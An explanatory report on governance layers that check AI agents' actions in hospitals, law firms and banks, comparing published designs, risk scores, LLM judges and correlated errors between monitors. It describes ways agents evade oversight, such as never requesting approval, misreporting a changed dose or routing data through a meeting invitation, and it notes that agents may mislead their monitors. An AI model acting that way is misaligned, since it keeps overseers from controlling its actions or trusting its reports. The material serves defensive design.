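The governance layer first checks identity, meaning which agent sent the request and for whom it is working. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats identity as a chain in which each member can pass on only permissions it already has. Here, a doctor delegates the paperwork to the discharge agent, which may delegate translation to another agent. The doctor may change a dose, the discharge agent may read the record and message the patient, and the translation agent may only read the draft. If the translation agent tried to message the patient, the governance layer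 would block the message, even though the doctor could have sent it.

The discharge agent has permission to send instructions, so the request moves on to the policy check, which compares the dose with the signed prescription and finds a mismatch. Other policy checks confirm that the phone number is the patient's and that the text contains nobody else's details. The risk check puts any changed dose in the top tier.

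| What the checks find | Response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches the signed prescription | Allow | The message goes out, and a doctor may review it later |
| The phone number belongs to someone else | Block | Nothing goes out, and the ward clerk corrects the number |
| The text includes the patient's insurance number | Modify | The software removes the number and sends the rest |
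| The dose differs from the signed prescription | Escalate | The message waits for the prescriber |

In this case the message is held. The prescriber sees the draft, the prescription and the ward note side by side, with the reason for the hold. If 40 mg is right, the prescriber corrects the draft. If they want 80 mg, they sign a new prescription before the message is sent, so that the instructions match the label on the bottle.

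Changing 80 to 40 automatically is risky because the software can't determine whether the draft is wrong or the prescription is out of date. Automatic changes are safest where there is only one right answer, as with the insurance number.

The log records the request, everyone in the chain, the rule that caused the hold, the doctor's decision and the time. It also records the version of the rule, so that an investigator can tell which version applied if the hospital later changes the rule. If the prescriber doesn't answer within half an hour, the software could alert a second doctor.

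The same steps work for a contract. Suppose a law firm's agent proposes to send the other side a draft that raises the client's maximum liability from £1 million to £5 million. The governance layer checks which client and solicitor the agent is working for and whether it may send drafts outside the firm. A fixed rule compares the figure with the client's written limit of £2 million. A language model looks for clauses that remove the liability cap without mentioning a figure, such as a promise to "make good all losses". The governance layer then holds the draft for the solicitor, because the other side might accept the offer as soon as it arrives.

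Before a bank files a suspicious activity report, a fixed rule can check that the listed transactions add up to the stated total, and a language model can check whether the bank's records support the written account. The report is then held for a compliance officer, who decides whether to file it. The hold must end well before the filing deadline, or a report waiting for an officer on holiday will be late.

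### Five published designs

The designs differ in where they put the check, when they involve a person and how much of the system anyone has built.

| Design | Where the check sits | When a person decides | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam | At seven points, from the agent's plan to the log | When a policy escalates the action | A working rule engine, tested with a simulated agent and infrastructure |
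| Pan and Hou | In a gateway that carries out every tool call | When the gateway rates the risk medium or high | A system in production use at chain businesses |
| *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* | In a separate approval service that the agent contacts | When the request meets set conditions | A design with specified interfaces and no reported deployment |
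| Dhar and colleagues | Before an agent opens patient data or acts | In the top two of four risk tiers | Code run on synthetic patient records, with no documented use on real patients |
| Cheng and colleagues | In rules attached to the agent's tools | When a rule requires approval or escalation | An illustrative e-mail agent, with no production trial |

Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), who work for the company Instil-it, present the hospital framework in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*. They call their load tests a pilot. Only Pan and Hou report production use, and their platform handles tasks such as staff schedules and training materials, which are much less dangerous than prescriptions.

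Tallam's design has the widest choice of responses. The software can pause an action, escalate it, modify it, defer it until some condition holds, roll it back afterwards, or narrow the agent's permissions. It refuses an action by pausing it indefinitely. Rollback can restore a cancelled appointment but cannot unsend an e-mail, so Tallam requires explicit authorisation for irreversible actions.

In Tallam's design, the software may escalate to a person, an external workflow or another agent with more authority. A buyer should check which of these "escalate" means, because if a second agent approves the 80 mg dose, no doctor has seen it.

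Cheng and colleagues are similarly unclear about what "hard" rules do. A hard rule in their list of policies blocks an agent from reading files of passwords and keys, but their sample code for such files, also marked "hard", requires human approval instead. A hospital that buys a "hard" rule against opioids should find out whether the rule blocks the order or only requires someone to confirm it.

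### Can the working agent go around the check?

An agent can affect things outside the system only through Pan and Hou's gateway. The gateway carries out each action itself, after checking the request's format, the user's permission, whether the action stays within the right organisation and location, how risky it is, and whether it repeats an earlier request. The check for repeats would matter in a clinic, where an agent that gets no reply from the pharmacy might send the same prescription twice. If a task needs approval, the gateway suspends it, and the task stays suspended even if the system restarts.

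Pan and Hou call bypassing the gateway "architecturally impossible", but this is true only if the agent has no other way in. If a hospital also gives the agent a web browser logged in to the patient portal, the agent can send the dose from there.

The separate approval service in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* is much easier to avoid, because it reviews an action only if the agent contacts it. The agent sends a request and either checks back for the decision or waits for the service to deliver it. The agent may also supply the facts and the criteria for approval. A faulty agent might never send the request, or might report a changed dose as unchanged. By the definition used here, the service is embedded only if something else stops the action until the decision arrives.

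The approval service usefully separates when a person must decide, who that person is, what they have to do and how the request reaches them. A hospital could combine the two designs, with the gateway holding the message and the approval service finding the doctor on duty. The gateway, rather than the working agent, should then request approval.

An agent can also get around a badly worded rule without bypassing any software. In Tallam's example, a company requires approval for e-mails to outsiders, so the agent adds an outsider to a meeting, and the invitation sends them the details. Tallam therefore requires approval for sending information outside the company, whatever tool the agent uses. In a hospital, the equivalent rule would cover every way dosing information can reach a patient, including appointment reminders.

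A sequence of actions can be harmful even when each action is allowed. If a rule escalates dose increases above 25%, two increases of 20% will pass, although together they raise the dose by 44%. The governance layer can catch this only if it keeps a record of earlier actions. Tallam's layer keeps one, and can also stop an agent that has opened one customer's records from opening another's in the same session.

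Tallam would prefer to check the whole plan before the agent starts. But few systems that run agents let outside software inspect a plan, though all of these systems allow a check just before the action. So a hospital that installs this architecture today may get only part of the intended protection.

### How does the software decide what is risky?

Pan and Hou calculate a risk score from four numbers:

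R = 0.35a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.15d.

Here, a is the type of operation (0 for reading, 0.3 for one change, 0.7 for a batch of changes); b is the number of records affected, scaled from 0 to 1; c is 1 if the task crosses an organisational boundary and 0 otherwise; and d is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 expert-labelled tasks.

The score has no term for how badly a mistake could hurt someone. If a hospital adopted it unchanged, a parking notice sent to every patient would score about 0.50, while a tenfold overdose for one patient would score about 0.11. Leaving out severity may be acceptable for shop schedules, but a hospital would need to add it.

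The printed rule for using the score also contradicts the description. Pan and Hou write that large changes across several brands get the fullest checks, but their formula, read literally, assigns every task that changes data to the middle level. Even a task that scores 0.745 would go there, although the top level starts above 0.60. Some production tasks did get the fullest checks, so the software probably works as described, but someone who copied the formula into a hospital system would introduce the error.

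Dhar and colleagues set the risk tier mainly by task and department. Giving medication is always "high" or "safety-critical", and anything in intensive care is at least "high". Clinical documentation and insurance claims are "medium", and any task not on the list is "low". Only the top two tiers require a clinician's review.

Discharge summaries aren't on the list, although Dhar and colleagues report time savings for them. On an ordinary ward, the instructions with the 80 mg dose would therefore be "low" risk. Even if they were classed as clinical documentation, they would be only "medium" risk, and neither tier requires a clinician to review them. It would be safer to escalate anything not on the list by default and to consider a document's contents as well as its type.

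The framework's formula for how ill a patient is also appears to contain a mistake in the printed version. It adds 0.08 × (22 − breathing rate), so faster breathing lowers the score, although Dhar and colleagues elsewhere treat more than 20 breaths a minute as a warning sign. A patient who takes 32 breaths a minute scores 1.6 points less than one who takes 12, a difference equivalent to nearly three chronic illnesses. Patients already labelled high-risk would still get a clinician's review, but some could be placed in too low a tier. Testing the formula on one patient with severe breathlessness would have exposed the problem.

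Another weakness appears in Cheng and colleagues' e-mail agent, where, according to its log, a language model decides whether the condition for human approval, "after email is generated", has been met. Ordinary software could check this without any judgement. If the model got it wrong, the request for approval might never reach a person.

### What these checks add to supervision

The clearest gain is that embedded checks can cover every message. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 sets of discharge instructions and 20 contain a wrong dose. Twelve of those doses differ from the signed prescription, and the other eight match a prescription that was itself wrong. A doctor who reviews a random 10% of the instructions and notices 70% of mistakes catches 1.4 errors on average. A fixed rule that compares every dose with the prescription catches all 12 mismatches before the messages go out, if the doses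 are machine-readable. It misses the other eight, so the hospital still needs a doctor to review a sample.

A fixed rule can run in a tiny fraction of a second, so it can check every action without delaying care. A language-model judge takes longer and costs more, so Pan and Hou use theirs only for riskier tasks.

Fixed rules apply the same limit regardless of the time of day or how many cases came before. A hospital should test each rule on cases with known answers before using it. A language-model judge is less predictable and may give different answers for two drafts that mean the same thing.

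Governance agents can help doctors with the cases that remain. For example, an agent can point out to the prescriber that the draft lists 80 mg but the prescription lists 40 mg. A specific question like this is easier to answer well than a request to approve a page of text. Tallam warns that approvals without enough context turn into rubber-stamping, but leaves the design of the approval screen as an open problem.

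The records can be better than an ordinary log. In Tallam's design, each record includes the rule that the software applied and a digital signature, and the records form a chain that breaks if someone deletes one from the middle. Deleting the newest record leaves no visible gap, so the hospital must regularly store proof of the newest record somewhere else.

### What do they leave to people?

A governance agent can apply a priority between competing values, but someone with authority has to choose the priority. In Kampik and colleagues' vaccination scenario, there isn't enough vaccine for everyone, and John asks for an early vaccination because he cares for a vulnerable relative. Once software has a rule, it can put carers ahead of or behind other healthy adults, but health officials have to choose the rule and defend it to the people who wait longer.

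Legal responsibility also stays with people and organisations. Grange and colleagues note that when an electrocardiogram machine suggests an interpretation of the heart trace, the person who interprets the trace remains legally responsible. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't change this, since neither program can compensate a patient or lose a licence.

A fixed rule also can't cover a situation that nobody thought of. Suppose the discharge instructions contain the right dose and go to the right phone, but the patient now lives in a care home where staff give out the tablets. Every check passes, and the staff never receive the new instructions. A language-model judge might notice the care home in the record, but the hospital can't count on it. Tallam accepts that the architecture stops an agent from exceeding its authority but doesn't improve poor decisions within that authority.

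| Work | Governance agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | Checks each one against the written rules | Review a sample of what the software allowed |
| Unclear or risky actions | Holds the action and gathers the evidence | Decide |
| Conflicts between values | Applies the chosen priority | Choose the priority and answer for it |
| Situations without a rule | Escalates any type of action not on its list | Decide the case and write a rule if needed |
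| Harm to a patient | Preserves the record | Investigate, explain and put things right |

### Who may change the rules?

The working agent should not be able to change the rules that govern it. Pan and Hou apply this to risk levels, so the working agent can't lower the level of its own task. The coordinator can lower it once the reason for the higher level is gone, and an administrator can lower it manually. Raising the level is much easier, because an unnecessary check usually wastes only some time.

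Hospitals could apply the same asymmetry to the rules themselves. A pharmacist who spots a problem at night should be able to tighten a rule at once, for example by sending every furosemide change to a doctor. Loosening a rule should take longer and involve at least two people.

Tallam wants security and platform teams to review and test policies as they would code, with a record of each version. That is sensible for a rule about passwords, but engineers shouldn't decide how large a dose change a patient can safely receive without a doctor's approval. The service's clinical lead should approve that limit. Engineers can then write the rule and run it on past cases to show how many more actions it would allow or hold. The supplier may propose changes but shouldn't make them alone, especially if it saves money when fewer cases reach a doctor, as Doctronic probably does in Utah.

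Some designs would relax the rules for human approval based on past decisions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* suggests that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, software may be able to take over those decisions safely. Before allowing this, a hospital should plant errors in some requests to check that reviewers are still reading them.

A supplier can also change the checks without editing any rules, by replacing the language model that acts as judge. In Pan and Hou's system, the Critic's decisions depend on the model behind it. They argue that their safeguards stay the same whichever model a customer uses, which is true of the gateway's fixed checks but not of the Critic. A hospital should therefore treat a new judge model as a change of policy, with the same tests and approvers.

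## Do governance agents make supervised systems safer?

In tests, governance agents stop most of the harmful actions they can check against a written rule or a patient's record, and a smaller share of other harmful actions. Nearly all these tests used simulated work, and none compared the health of patients treated with and without a governance agent.

A fair test has to count the harmful actions the governance agent stops, the good actions it blocks and the cases it sends to people, and then record what happened to the patients or clients. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own, since software that blocked everything would stop every harmful action.

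Suppose a working agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. One governance agent holds 17 of the 20, along with 7% of the good actions. Doctors receive 86 held actions, about one in five of them harmful. Another governance agent holds the same 17 but also 54% of the good actions. Doctors receive 546 held actions, one in 32 of them harmful, and approval fatigue will probably set in. Holding a harmful action helps the patient only if the doctor then makes the right decision in time.

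### Better instructions for the working agent

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), also written CHI-Bench, tests AI agents on 75 administrative tasks in a simulator of 20 healthcare apps. The tasks cover hospitals' requests for prior authorisation, insurers' reviews of those requests, and care plans for patients who need long-term help. Agents work from a handbook of 1,290 documents and can't undo a step after submitting it. An agent passes a task only if fixed checks and a language-model judge both accept the result. The best of 30 combinations of model and software passed 28% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in May 2026.

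In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) added a general governance procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agent's instructions. The table shows the share of prior authorisation tasks that six models passed.

| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 28% |
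| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24% | 16% |

The procedure did less well on the other kinds of tasks. Gemini's average score on insurers' reviews fell by 0.25 with the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6-sol passed two of 24 care management tasks with the procedure and six without it.

These samples are very small. The rise from 24% to 40% is four tasks out of 25, and the 95% confidence intervals (12–43% and 23–59%) overlap heavily. Johnson and Naimi ran most tasks only once, and when they repeated five borderline tasks, two results changed. The gains for Gemini and Kimi 2.7-code are harder to attribute to chance, because five tasks changed from fail to pass for each model and none changed the other way.

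Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure takes up some of the limited capacity a model needs for the task, so only models with capacity to spare can benefit. That fits their results on small models, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 gained nothing.

A more specific instruction worked better on prior authorisation. For each case, Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a definition of completed work, drawn from the case's policy and published standards but not from the benchmark's answers. The model passed 17 of 25 tasks (68%) with one attempt at each. However, they had refined the definitions after seeing which of the same 25 tasks failed, so some of the gain may not carry over to new cases. Without the case-specific facts, the model passed 12 of 25 (48%). They argue that the general part of the instructions transfers, because the lower limit of the confidence interval for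 this result (30%) is above the original 24%. This comparison ignores the uncertainty in the 24%, which has a confidence interval extending to 43%.

With a weaker model, Qwen3.6, the agent succeeded on two of 20 tasks. Adding one sentence telling it to reread everything it wrote to the system raised that to four, while the full procedure lowered it to one. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add. For example, an agent that reports sending a referral should check that the referral is in the record.

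The procedure also seems to have discouraged caution by telling the agent to drive each case to its "correct terminal status". In some tasks, a tool recommended submitting a request even though the case contained a reason not to, and one model always followed the recommendation. Johnson and Naimi rewrote the paragraph so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating also counted as finishing the job. The score on one task, which their other changes hadn't improved, then rose from no marks to full marks. They haven't checked whether the new wording makes agents refuse too often. Still, if a clinic tells its agent to complete every renewal, the agent will probably escalate too few.

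None of these experiments tested a governance agent in the sense used here, because the working agent could ignore the instructions it received and no separate software could stop it. Johnson and Naimi say they tested only part of their framework, without its enforced rules or human approval gates. A higher pass rate also doesn't show that the agent took fewer harmful actions.

### Separate software that enforces rules

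*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of a separate overseer for access to patient records. The overseer used a language model to turn written access rules into code, which then allowed or refused each request. The 316 test cases involved physicians, nurses and administrators, and the rules forbade 162 of the requests. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the published accuracy rates for GPT-4.

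| Where the rules were applied | Forbidden requests missed (of 162) | Permitted requests refused (of 154) |
|---|---|---|
| In the working agent's own prompt | 15 | 45 |
| By a separate language-model judge | 0 | 8 |
| By GuardAgent's code | 4 | 0 |

Both separate overseers did much better than rules in the working agent's prompt. Those rules also left the agent correctly answering only about 3% of the permitted questions.

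GuardAgent was slightly more accurate than the judge, but its errors were forbidden requests that it allowed, which a hospital worried about privacy would fear most. The judge's errors would cause more disruption. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were forbidden, the judge would wrongly refuse about 500 permitted ones. GuardAgent refused none of the 154 permitted requests in the test, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, or nearly 200 wrong refusals in the same 10,000 requests. GuardAgent also missed 20 of 100 violations of a second set of rules, for websites, one of which barred people without a driving licence from renting a car.

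Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how many such rules need a language model to enforce them. They found that ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for customer service agents, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. When the rules that code could enforce were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed checks removed a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries a safer action.

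None of these tests used a bank's or law firm's files, so the customer service rules are the nearest equivalent to compliance work. One rule forbids an airline's agent to cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. The database check on a law firm's citations would be a similar rule. The medical figure is less certain because a language model wrote the medical rules. Ordinary code also couldn't enforce a ban on inventing information, a rule that matters greatly in both medicine and law.

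A hospital can't rely on a general safety filter instead. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that two such filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical questions, respectively. When Xiang and colleagues tried a version of Llama Guard on record access, it caught only about five of the 162 forbidden requests. The filter is designed to detect harmful language, and an administrator's request for a patient's diagnosis contains none.

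### Software that judges clinical actions

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) arranged language-model agents like a hospital hierarchy, in which a "nurse" can pass a case to a "physician" or "specialist". They report that this system beat other methods on four of five medical safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke bad ones, compared with 60.6% for the next best method. Feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on triage problems from 40% to 60%.

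Removing the first tier lowered performance the most. Using the strongest models in that tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest models throughout, so a hospital shouldn't try to save money by using weaker models for the first check. But these benchmarks mostly score answers, so they can't measure how many good actions the hierarchy would delay.

Ghafouri (2026) measured false alarms directly in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* She took 193 correct runs from a simulated health record system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six language models that anyone can download judged each run separately. The table shows the models' average results when they were asked to check every step. The last two columns show how much more often the models flagged a faulty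 copy than its correct original.

| What the judge could see | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags if the error left the final answer unchanged | Extra flags if it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | 54% | −1 point | 0 points |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 46 points | 16 points |
| Also the record system's replies | 7% | 81 points | 68 points |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 points | 59 points |

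A judge who sees only the final answer can't detect an error that leaves it unchanged, and neither can a doctor who reads only the agent's summary. The judges became useful when they could see what the record returned. Seeing the agent's reasoning added nothing overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value such as a blood result. A governance agent should therefore check the record directly, because the agent it monitors may mislead it.

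Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge either. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. But Ghafouri's set contained only 12 errors of the highest severity, and no clinician had reviewed the severity ratings. Stronger models might do better than the six she tested.

### What happens after the alarm

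A false alarm can damage good work as well as waste a doctor's time. *CURA* (2026) describes a supervisor for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, not medical ones. It raised an alarm in 46 of 290 runs that had succeeded without it. When the researchers repeated those 46 runs with the supervisor able to intervene, 38 succeeded again. Two of the eight failures happened without any intervention, so the supervisor can't have caused all eight.

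The alarm was much better at identifying difficult tasks than the supervisor was at fixing them. Of the 69 tasks the alarm escalated, 46 failed on the supervised rerun, compared with only two of the other 292 tasks. The alarm would therefore be a good way to choose cases for a person to review.

Asking an agent to revise its plan may work better for some actions. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of trials. Checking only their text reduced this to 8.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When software checked the proposed action and asked for a new plan, unsafe access to healthcare data fell to zero. No agent switched to another unsafe action in 31 revisions, though the true rate of such switches could be as high as about 10%.

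The amount of work left for people depends on how well a system identifies its own doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested AI systems on clinical audits, such as deciding whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, which is still far too low for treatment decisions, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, despite being slightly more accurate on its own.

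The figures closest to clinical practice come from a developer. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) covers Polaris, an AI system that talks to patients by phone and has specialist agents for test results, medicines and escalation. Between versions 3 and 4, the share of calls it escalated fell from 3.4% to 0.77%, and the escalation agent's error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. It is encouraging that both fell, because a system that escalates less will often miss more. But comparing two versions can't show what the specialist agents contribute, and the calls may have changed between versions. A hospital would learn more by randomly assigning similar calls to the system with and without the specialist agents, under close human supervision.

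### When two checks make the same mistake

How much a second check helps depends on how often it misses the same dangerous actions as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% still get through and the second check adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the dangerous actions, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

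p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both miss 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Per 1,000 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Defenders of layered checks reply that a hospital can reduce the overlap by combining different models, fixed rules and outside data. The evidence for using different models is disappointing. Gorbett and colleagues read models' internal signals about whether claims were true and found average correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The two middle rows use these figures. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the signals another way, mixing families raised the share slightly.

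Accuracy matters more than using models from different families. If two checks whose misses have a correlation of 0.36 each missed 5% instead of 10%, they would jointly miss about 2%, which is a bigger improvement than replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges would have. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

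Models sold under different brand names can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes.

The overlap in models' errors varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics benchmark, but that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. These tests used general questions, so a hospital can't infer the overlap in its own systems from them.

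The case for fixed rules is stronger. Ghafouri's language-model judges and a rule-based checker that could read the full record together caught 97% of the planted errors. A simple comparison will always find a wrong number that a language model may overlook in a long record. The catch rate would probably be lower in a real hospital, because the checker covered many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted. She had also used the checker to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on them.

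Outside data can also fill gaps in the patient's record. Even two excellent checks will both miss an allergy if they use the same record and the allergy isn't in it, a problem that doctors and software share in Utah's pilot. A pharmacy's records or a question to the patient might reveal the allergy. Ghafouri's results show that a judge does far better with the record than without it, but they don't show how much a second source would add.

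A hospital can detect some mistakes that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A hospital could do the same with claims about whether a dose matches the prescription. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, because the claims can't both be true. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the mistake.

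A hospital can learn more by planting errors. If it planted 300 dangerous actions and its checks together caught all of them, it could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such errors would get past every check. With two checks that each miss 10% of errors, the hospital should expect both to miss about 13 of the 300 if their misses have a correlation of 0.36, and about three if their misses are independent.
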